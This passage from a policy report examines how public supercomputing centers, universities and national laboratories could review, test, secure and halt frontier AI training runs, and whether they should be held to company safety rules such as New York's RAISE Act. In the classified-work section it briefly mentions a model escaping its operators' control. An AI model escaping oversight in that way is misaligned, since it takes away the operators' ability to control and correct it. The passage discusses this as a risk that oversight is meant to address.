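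RAND expects the large size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice. Size helps less at a supercomputing center, where scientists move huge files every day. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer them in under three minutes. The center would need an alarm for any transfer of the weights as well as for unusually large transfers.

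In May 2026 the US government published a security plan for supercomputers (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). It adapts 60 standard federal controls to these machines and names AI models among the things to protect. Several contributors work at national laboratories. The plan builds on the government's "moderate" set of controls, while RAND's SL4 calls for a "high" standard, so a center that followed the plan would probably still be vulnerable to the best state hackers.

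Strong protection isn't justified for every model. If a team has tested its model and will publish the weights next week, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing them. The weights need the most protection until testing is finished, and permanently if the model fails the tests.

#### Open and classified systems at the laboratories

The weapons laboratories keep their classified systems on networks with no connection to the internet. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that even these networks aren't immune to attack, but that the unclassified research systems around them are more exposed. These less restricted systems often host AI training, shared datasets and cloud tools. Each company or university that joins a project also gives attackers another place to break in.

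A laboratory could train a dangerous model on a classified system, but most outside scientists couldn't use it, and foreign partners almost certainly couldn't. Machines meant for open science, such as Argonne's Solstice, would lose much of their purpose if they were classified. CSIS also raises a risk that a university doesn't face, which is that if foreign spies broke into a weapons laboratory to steal a commercial AI model, the US government might think they were after nuclear secrets and respond much more forcefully.

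### Who can stop a training run

Canceling a run is technically easy. The team can cancel its own job, and the center's administrators can cancel anyone's. Many centers limit how long a job can last, so a long training run must restart repeatedly from saved copies. The center could stop the run by refusing the next restart. But it is often unclear who has the right to decide to stop a run.

The University of Bath's response to a 2020 attack on its supercomputer, Balena, shows how informal the arrangements can be. The university had no plan for a security incident on the machine. Late on Monday, May 11, Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded a warning about attacks elsewhere. Staff formed a team the next day and asked Davenport to lead it, although no organization chart showed Davenport's role overseeing the machine. On Wednesday afternoon the system's administrator concluded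 that attackers had broken in. The security manager agreed, and the machine was offline within an hour, about 40 hours after the first warning.

Balena stayed offline for nine days. The team worked well together, but the university's email system had been marking the team's messages about the attack as spam. The senior official responsible for research heard about the attack through a rumor six days after the shutdown. Davenport recalls being told that the university was lucky to have had someone "on the ball".

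Centers can now act faster when they see a technical threat. When one of the Linux flaws became public on April 30, 2026, the Swiss university EPFL closed the login points to its clusters but let running jobs continue, according to EPFL's *Security Incident* (2026). A team training a model there could not have logged in to check on the run, so only the center's staff could have stopped it. In May, the Hamburg University of Technology shut down its cluster completely after the third serious flaw in three weeks, according to TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026). EGI also put pressure on sites from outside by giving them until May 13 to deal with the first flaw and warning that it might suspend those that didn't.

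In all these cases the staff were protecting the machine, which is plainly their job. Suppose instead an evaluator found that a half-trained model gave good advice on making nerve agents. The software would be working normally, and the team would be within its approved project. A system administrator would have no obvious rule to apply and might hesitate to cancel a professor's award on one evaluator's word.

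#### Universities, consortia and laboratories

At a university, the lead researcher normally controls the project, and the cluster's staff control the machine. A senior administrator could order both to stop, but would first need to hear about the problem and be willing to face a likely complaint about academic freedom. A university could name in advance one official who can pause a run for a few days while experts look at the evidence.

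In a consortium, authority over a training run is divided among more institutions. Empire AI owns its machine, so its board could presumably withdraw a project's computing time, but the member universities employ the researchers. In a project like OpenEuroLLM, several partners may also hold copies of the weights, and one of them could continue training on another computer after the coordinator had stopped the main run. An effective agreement to stop training would have to cover those copies as well as the main computer.

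The national laboratories have a stronger tradition of stopping dangerous work. The Department of Energy's safety rules let laboratory workers halt work that exposes employees to serious hazards. The standard safety clause in the operating contracts also lets the federal contracting officer order a stop if the contractor's conduct puts the public in imminent danger. These rules deal mainly with dangers such as radiation and toxic chemicals. A contracting officer could try to apply the clause to an AI model, but the contractor could reply that an unreleased model poses no imminent danger. The department could settle this by listing dangerous model abilities in the contract as grounds for a stop.

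Funders and allocation programs can also stop a project by withholding the next part of a staged award. They can do this only at the agreed checkpoints, so someone still needs the authority to stop the project between them.

### Protection for staff who raise concerns

The first person to notice a problem may be a doctoral student or a junior engineer, who needs to be able to report it without being fired. Whistleblower protections in the state AI laws may not cover public universities or federal laboratories, but some older laws do.

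A federal statute protects employees of government contractors and grant recipients who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" connected with the contract or grant. It covers the staff of Argonne's contractor and many university researchers. They can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but the statute doesn't protect people who go straight to a newspaper. The Department of Energy also has a complaint procedure for contractors' employees.

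These protections are more useful to an engineer who finds that a laboratory has faked a safety test than to one who fears what a half-trained model might become. The law requires only a reasonable belief, but a "specific" danger is hard to show before anyone has tested the model properly. It is also unclear whether the law covers a student on a fellowship, who may not be an employee, or a project that receives public computing time but no federal money.

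The EU's general whistleblower law covers public bodies as well as companies, and since August 2026 it has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It also covers trainees and volunteers, which makes it broader than the American statute. But it only protects people who report a breach of the law, and the AI Act doesn't apply to a model that a university trains purely for research. A researcher worried about such a model may have no breach of the Act to report, however dangerous the model is.

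China's 2026 rules require institutions and officials to provide channels for reporting ethics violations, but the article that does so doesn't mention retaliation.

Legal protection for people who raise concerns is also limited in practice. A young scientist depends on a supervisor for references and sometimes for a visa, and the supervisor can write a lukewarm reference without breaking any law. A reporting channel outside the project, perhaps at the host center or the funder, would help more than another statute. It would also bring the concern to someone who could test the model or pause the run.

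### The four abilities by institution

In the table, "documented" means a published rule or record supports the entry. An institution may have an ability marked "unknown" but not have described it publicly.

| Institution | Review the plan | Test the model | Secure the weights | Stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US university | Documented at Stanford for some grants | Relevant specialists documented; time and clearances unknown | Risks of shared machines documented; protection of particular models unknown | Control of jobs documented; authority over a dangerous model unknown |
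| European university or host center | Documented for science and efficiency; misuse review unknown | Documented for Apertus; unknown elsewhere | Breaches documented in 2020 | Documented for cyberattacks; unknown for a dangerous model |
| Research consortium | Unknown for misuse | Documented for Apertus; unknown elsewhere | Depends on each host center | Unknown across all partners |
| US national laboratory, open system | Documented for science and export control; misuse review unknown | Expertise documented; staffing for its own models unknown | Greater exposure than classified systems documented | Documented for physical hazards; unknown for a dangerous model |
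| US weapons laboratory, classified system | Unknown for AI models | Nuclear expertise documented; staffing for its own models unknown | Closed networks documented; security level unknown | Documented for physical hazards; unknown for a dangerous model |
| Chinese university or institute | Legal duty documented for sensitive research | Unknown | Alleged theft from the Tianjin center; unknown elsewhere | Legal power documented; actual use unknown |

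## Arguments over holding public centers to company rules

Few public institutions have shown that they can test, secure and stop a large training run as the company rules require. A legislature could exempt public centers from those rules, apply the rules to them in full, or place duties on the center that hosts the machine. Legislators, companies and a few academics argued over exemptions while New York was writing its RAISE Act, but universities said very little in public.

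### Universities in the RAISE Act debate

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than today's law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as helping to kill or seriously injure 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a rewrite that dropped the ban, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

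The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies and universities, campaigned against the bill. In a letter to legislative leaders, it called the duties "unworkable" and predicted "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models" (AI Alliance, 2025). It mainly objected that developers who publish a model can't control what other people do with it. In November the group began advertising that the bill would "stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

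New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Dartmouth were among the Alliance's members, but membership doesn't show that they opposed the bill. Field asked nine academic institutions whether they knew about the advertisements. Eight didn't reply, and Northeastern replied but didn't provide a comment in time. Field also describes some of these universities' partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, but those are weak evidence about this campaign because neither company is among the Alliance members that Field names.

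The bill exempted the universities' own research, so it wasn't obviously at risk. The universities may have worried more about losing access to companies' open models.

One management professor, Cameron Miller of Syracuse University, did object on academic grounds. Miller argued in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law* that the exemption's "ambiguous language" failed to clearly protect partnerships between universities and companies. But these partnerships are also where a company could most easily abuse an exemption.

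### The case for exempting public centers

The argument for an exemption has four premises:

1. Academic training runs are small.
2. Academic teams have no commercial pressure to cut corners.
3. The cost of compliance would end their work.
4. Public institutions already answer to the public.

Academic training runs have been small so far, and no public center in the United States or Europe is known to have passed even the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP. But small size is an odd reason for an exemption, because the rules' compute threshold already excludes small runs, and runs that pass it are no longer small. An exemption based on size would mainly help a university that modified someone else's very large model. A legislature could address that case more simply by counting only the university's own computing toward the threshold.

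Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects academics to fall ever further behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a leading run could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which no academic group could afford. Argonne's planned Solstice machine would need about 63 years for a run that size. But the legal thresholds are thousands of times lower, and a team doesn't have to raise the money if a government gives it the computing time.

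The premise about commercial pressure comes from Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly. Asked about the bill's scope on *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores pointed to companies' incentives to skip their safety plans and added that "we just don't see those same sort of incentives in academic research". A New York State Senate press release similarly promised that no company would have an incentive to "cut corners or put profits over safety". Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that Bores also thought companies' behavior hadn't matched their earlier voluntary commitments.

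Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* gives an example of how competition can shorten safety testing. A company spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a rival that spent only three, so it cuts testing for its next model to three months.

Universities have reasons to hurry even though they don't lose customers this way. Scientists want to publish first, grants of computing time expire, and officials promise results by a certain date. NASA had no profits to protect in January 1986, when it launched the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings about the cold. The official investigation found that pressure to meet an ambitious launch schedule had contributed to the disaster. Bores is probably right that academics feel less commercial pressure, but that doesn't mean they will test a model carefully.

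Compliance costs are a more serious problem. American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, part of an industry campaign, argued that smaller companies were "least equipped to absorb" the documentation and outside review. The same would be true of a research group with five members and no lawyer. Belfield, however, thinks compliance would cost "a small fraction" of what it costs to develop a model.

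Both can be right. At the prices assumed earlier, a ten-person testing team would cost $2.5 million a year. That is about 2–4% of the value of the computing in a run of 10^26 FLOP, but about 18–45% for a run of 10^25, depending on the chips. Academic teams also usually get their computing time free but would have to pay evaluators in cash. A project with $56 million of donated computing might have only $1 million to spend on everything else, so a testing requirement could end it. The public body that donates the time could prevent this by also paying for the tests.

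Some of the complaints about cost are also out of date. When a coalition of industry and free-market groups objected to New York's bill in 2025, it singled out the annual independent audits, which the current law doesn't require.

Public centers are accountable to the public, but this supports only a limited exemption. State universities must release many records on request, and national laboratories answer to the Department of Energy and Congress. These controls can expose a bad decision afterwards, but they don't require anyone to test a model before release. The argument also applies poorly to New York's exemption. State universities already fall outside the act's definition of a "person", so the exemption mainly benefits private universities such as Columbia, which are less open to public scrutiny.

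The case for exemption therefore supports giving universities money and simpler paperwork, but it gives little reason to excuse them from testing a very capable model.

### The case for equal duties

The opposite argument has three premises:

1. A model's danger depends on what it can do, whoever owns it.
2. Academic teams often publish their weights, which spreads a dangerous ability further.
3. An exemption invites companies to train through university partners.

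California and Illinois come closest to holding public centers to company rules, because neither exempts academic research. Belfield also proposes extra scrutiny for any system trained with more than a certain amount of computing, although those proposals were written with companies in mind.

In R Street Institute's letter *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition opposed to regulation asked why the bill would "exempt any of them" if models are inherently dangerous. The coalition supported Empire AI, the state-backed computing consortium, and took its exemption as an admission that the whole bill was unnecessary. The exemption doesn't show that, because Bores based it on academics' incentives and didn't claim that their models were harmless. If the coalition is right that similar models deserve similar treatment, the state could just as consistently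 regulate Empire AI as drop the bill.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, offers a better reason to treat institutions differently. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that the law should regulate "the corporate entity" instead of the model, because companies can change their models almost weekly and a threshold that catches only leading models today will soon catch many ordinary ones. Regulating the company would also cover its security, its internal use of AI and models too small to reach the threshold. A university that trained one large model wouldn't resemble such a company.

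But the argument from constant updates is weaker for universities, which usually publish a fixed version that outsiders can test. Ball's argument is also mostly about what a government can regulate effectively, and it doesn't show that Columbia's model would be safer than an identical one from Google.

Many academic projects do release their models openly, though a university may keep its model private. Ball thought in April 2025 that the benefits of leading open models probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change.

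Identical duties also make less sense for openly released models, because a university can't monitor or withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Hochul acknowledged part of this problem in her signing memo. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, if an unrelated person has modified a model, the original developer's incident report may explain how little the developer knows about what happened. To protect the public equally well, a university that publishes weights might need stricter testing before release and lighter reporting duties afterwards.

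### A company-funded run at an exempt university

Under the partnership loophole, for example, a company that has never trained a frontier model could pay Columbia to train one with more than 10^26 FLOP. Columbia's researchers would publish papers about the training, and the university would then transfer the model to the company, which would sell access to it.

An early text of the RAISE Act exempted colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but it also addressed transfers of their models. According to the New York State Senate, anyone who received "full intellectual property rights" to a frontier model became its "large developer", provided the previous owner kept none of those rights. The recipient would then have had to meet the act's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the exemption in the act Governor Hochul signed as covering research "not subsequently assigned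 to another party", which suggests that a similar rule remained.

The transfer clause would have been easy to avoid. If Columbia had kept the right to use the model in its classes, the clause wouldn't have applied, because Columbia wouldn't have transferred all its rights. An exclusive license could have given the company the same commercial benefit without any transfer of ownership. The clause also took effect only "after such transfer". Other developers had to write a safety protocol before training their first large model, but an exempt university didn't, so the company could have received a model trained without one.

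Under the same text, courts were to disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to avoid liability. That provision would have applied only to affiliated companies, and a university isn't an affiliate of its sponsor.

The amended act has no transfer clause. The New York State Senate's text imposes the duties on whoever "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model with the required computing power. A company that already trains such models would gain little from the arrangement, because it must publish a transparency report before it deploys any new frontier model. The company in the example has never trained one, so it could argue that it isn't a frontier developer.

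New York could reasonably argue that the company "initiated" the training by paying for it, or that the company and Columbia acted in concert. It could also deny that Columbia was doing academic research, since the university was making a product to order. The company would answer that Columbia started the run, used the computing power and published real science. If a court accepted that, nobody would owe New York a safety report on a model that New Yorkers could buy. Columbia would still have duties in California and Illinois if the model were available there.

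The EU's AI Act handles this case better because it treats a company that has a model developed and sells it under its own name as the provider. New York could adopt similar wording. It could also end the exemption on the day the parties sign an agreement giving a sponsor any commercial right to the model. Columbia could still take a company's money for research and stay exempt if the company got no special rights to the result.

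It isn't clear how many companies would use the loophole. No such arrangement is publicly known, and a company would have to share its methods with academics who want to publish them. The current duties are also light enough that a rich company may not bother to avoid them. The loophole would become more attractive if New York brought back the audits or the ban on risky releases.

Congress could also postpone the question. A federal discussion draft would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to UIDP, an association of universities and companies. UIDP warns that laws on how universities use AI in areas such as hiring and admissions could still apply, so the suspension would not be "a blanket exemption" for them.

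### The case for duties on the host center

The argument for regulating the host center also has three premises:

1. The center sees every large run on its machine, and nobody else does.
2. Such centers are few and publicly funded.
3. A center can attach conditions to computing time without new legislation.

Belfield again comes closest to this view, proposing regular usage reports and audits for the largest data centers and suggesting that "the labs and data centres responsible" for rule-breaking runs could face sanctions. The aim is to detect secret training. In one proposed method, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

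A public center wouldn't need anything so elaborate, since its accounting records already show who used which chips. But it can't monitor training done elsewhere, as with Genesis-Science-1 or part of Tilde's model. Rules for host centers would therefore miss some public projects unless they also required teams to declare their outside computing.

The second premise is the strongest. Of the six public machines compared earlier, only four could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, even if one team used the whole machine. A regulator could easily keep in touch with so few centers. Governments already pay for the machines, so they could also pay for shared safety staff.

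New York is setting up a center at Binghamton University that will use Empire AI's computing power to test powerful AI systems, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). If the state also asked the center to test the largest models trained on Empire AI's machines, the consortium wouldn't have to hire its own evaluators.

The third premise is true of most allocation programs, and conditions on computing time are probably the quickest reform available, but a funder that adds a condition without legislation can drop it just as easily. Funders also tend to judge a center by the science it supports, which gives the center a reason to be lenient with a famous project. The center's main penalty is to refuse more computing time, which may not matter to a team that already has its model weights.

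Host centers may also fear being blamed for anything their checks miss, which would give them a reason not to look very hard. The law could reduce this problem by making each center responsible only for tasks it can do, such as securing its storage, keeping records of large runs and confirming that independent tests took place. The training team would still be responsible for assessing the model and deciding how to release it.

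### A publicly run frontier laboratory

Some people want governments to do much more than host academic projects. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models jointly with companies, at sites with extensive security. The project would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and eventually absorb the remaining separate projects. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate and secure than projects led by large companies or single countries, and would be "less prone to misuse".

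A joint project could well reduce competition between the participating companies, but it might not reduce competition with China, and political leaders who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars would want results. Absorbing the other projects would also leave fewer outside experts who understood the technology well enough to criticize it.

The usual arguments for exempting academics wouldn't apply to such a laboratory, because its runs would be enormous by design and its budget could easily cover a large testing team. Belfield proposes it alongside national regulation and an international agency with inspectors, so he doesn't treat public ownership as a substitute for oversight. If the project succeeded, it would hold the most capable models in the world, and a weak safety process there could do more harm than one at any university.

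### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. Bores assumes that academics are less likely than companies to skip safety tests. Funders could check this by recording which tests each large project planned, which it ran and how it responded to bad results. A few pilot projects would show how much compliance costs a university. Universities could also disclose which sponsors have rights to their large models, so legislators would know whether the partnership loophole matters in practice.

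The AI Alliance's claim that training compute is "a bad proxy for actual risk" is partly a factual question. If the Alliance is right, the compute thresholds are wrong for companies and universities alike. That would favor testing more models directly, including small academic ones, which most opponents of the RAISE Act did not want.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Some people would accept a small chance of disaster to keep research free from official control, while others would accept slower science to reduce that chance. A company may also think it unfair that a university can offer a similar model under lighter rules. Someone who sees the university's model as a public good might think the difference is justified.

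Conditions on computing time also give officials more influence over research, which will worry anyone who expects political interference. A general law enforced through the courts would limit that influence, but it would take longer to write and be harder to update as the technology changed.

### Oversight of classified work

Classified training needs separate treatment because most company rules rely on publication. A weapons laboratory can't post a detailed report on a model it trained to plan cyberattacks. The state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

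The case against adding another overseer is that these laboratories already have strict security and a clear chain of command, and that every additional person who learns about a secret model could leak it. These are good reasons to keep the number of overseers small.

Classification doesn't remove the need for oversight. A classified model can escape its operators' control or give bad advice just as a public one can, and an insider can steal it. The government may also have trained it to do things that a company would try to prevent. Secrecy keeps away the outside scientists, customers and journalists who might otherwise notice a mistake, so someone who has a security clearance but doesn't run the project must also check it.

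Inspectors general and the congressional committees responsible for defense and intelligence could help because they can see classified records, but they have few people able to test a model. Another weapons laboratory would have the right experts. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on nuclear weapons and could likewise test each other's models. But both belong to the same department and may share its assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

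The best arrangement would probably combine them. One laboratory could test another's model, and an independent board with security clearances, like the nuclear safety board described earlier, could review the results. If the board thought a run was too dangerous, the Secretary of Energy would have to stop it or explain to the congressional committees why it should continue. Military and intelligence agencies that trained their own models would need an equivalent process, since the Secretary of Energy has no authority over those agencies.

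Such a board could judge whether a model for cyberattacks stays under its operators' control, but elected officials and, in some cases, the courts should decide whether the country uses that model against an enemy.

Each year, the government could still publish the number of classified runs above 10^26 FLOP and how many of them had an independent review. Even those numbers might help an adversary, so the government might have to delay publishing them by several years.
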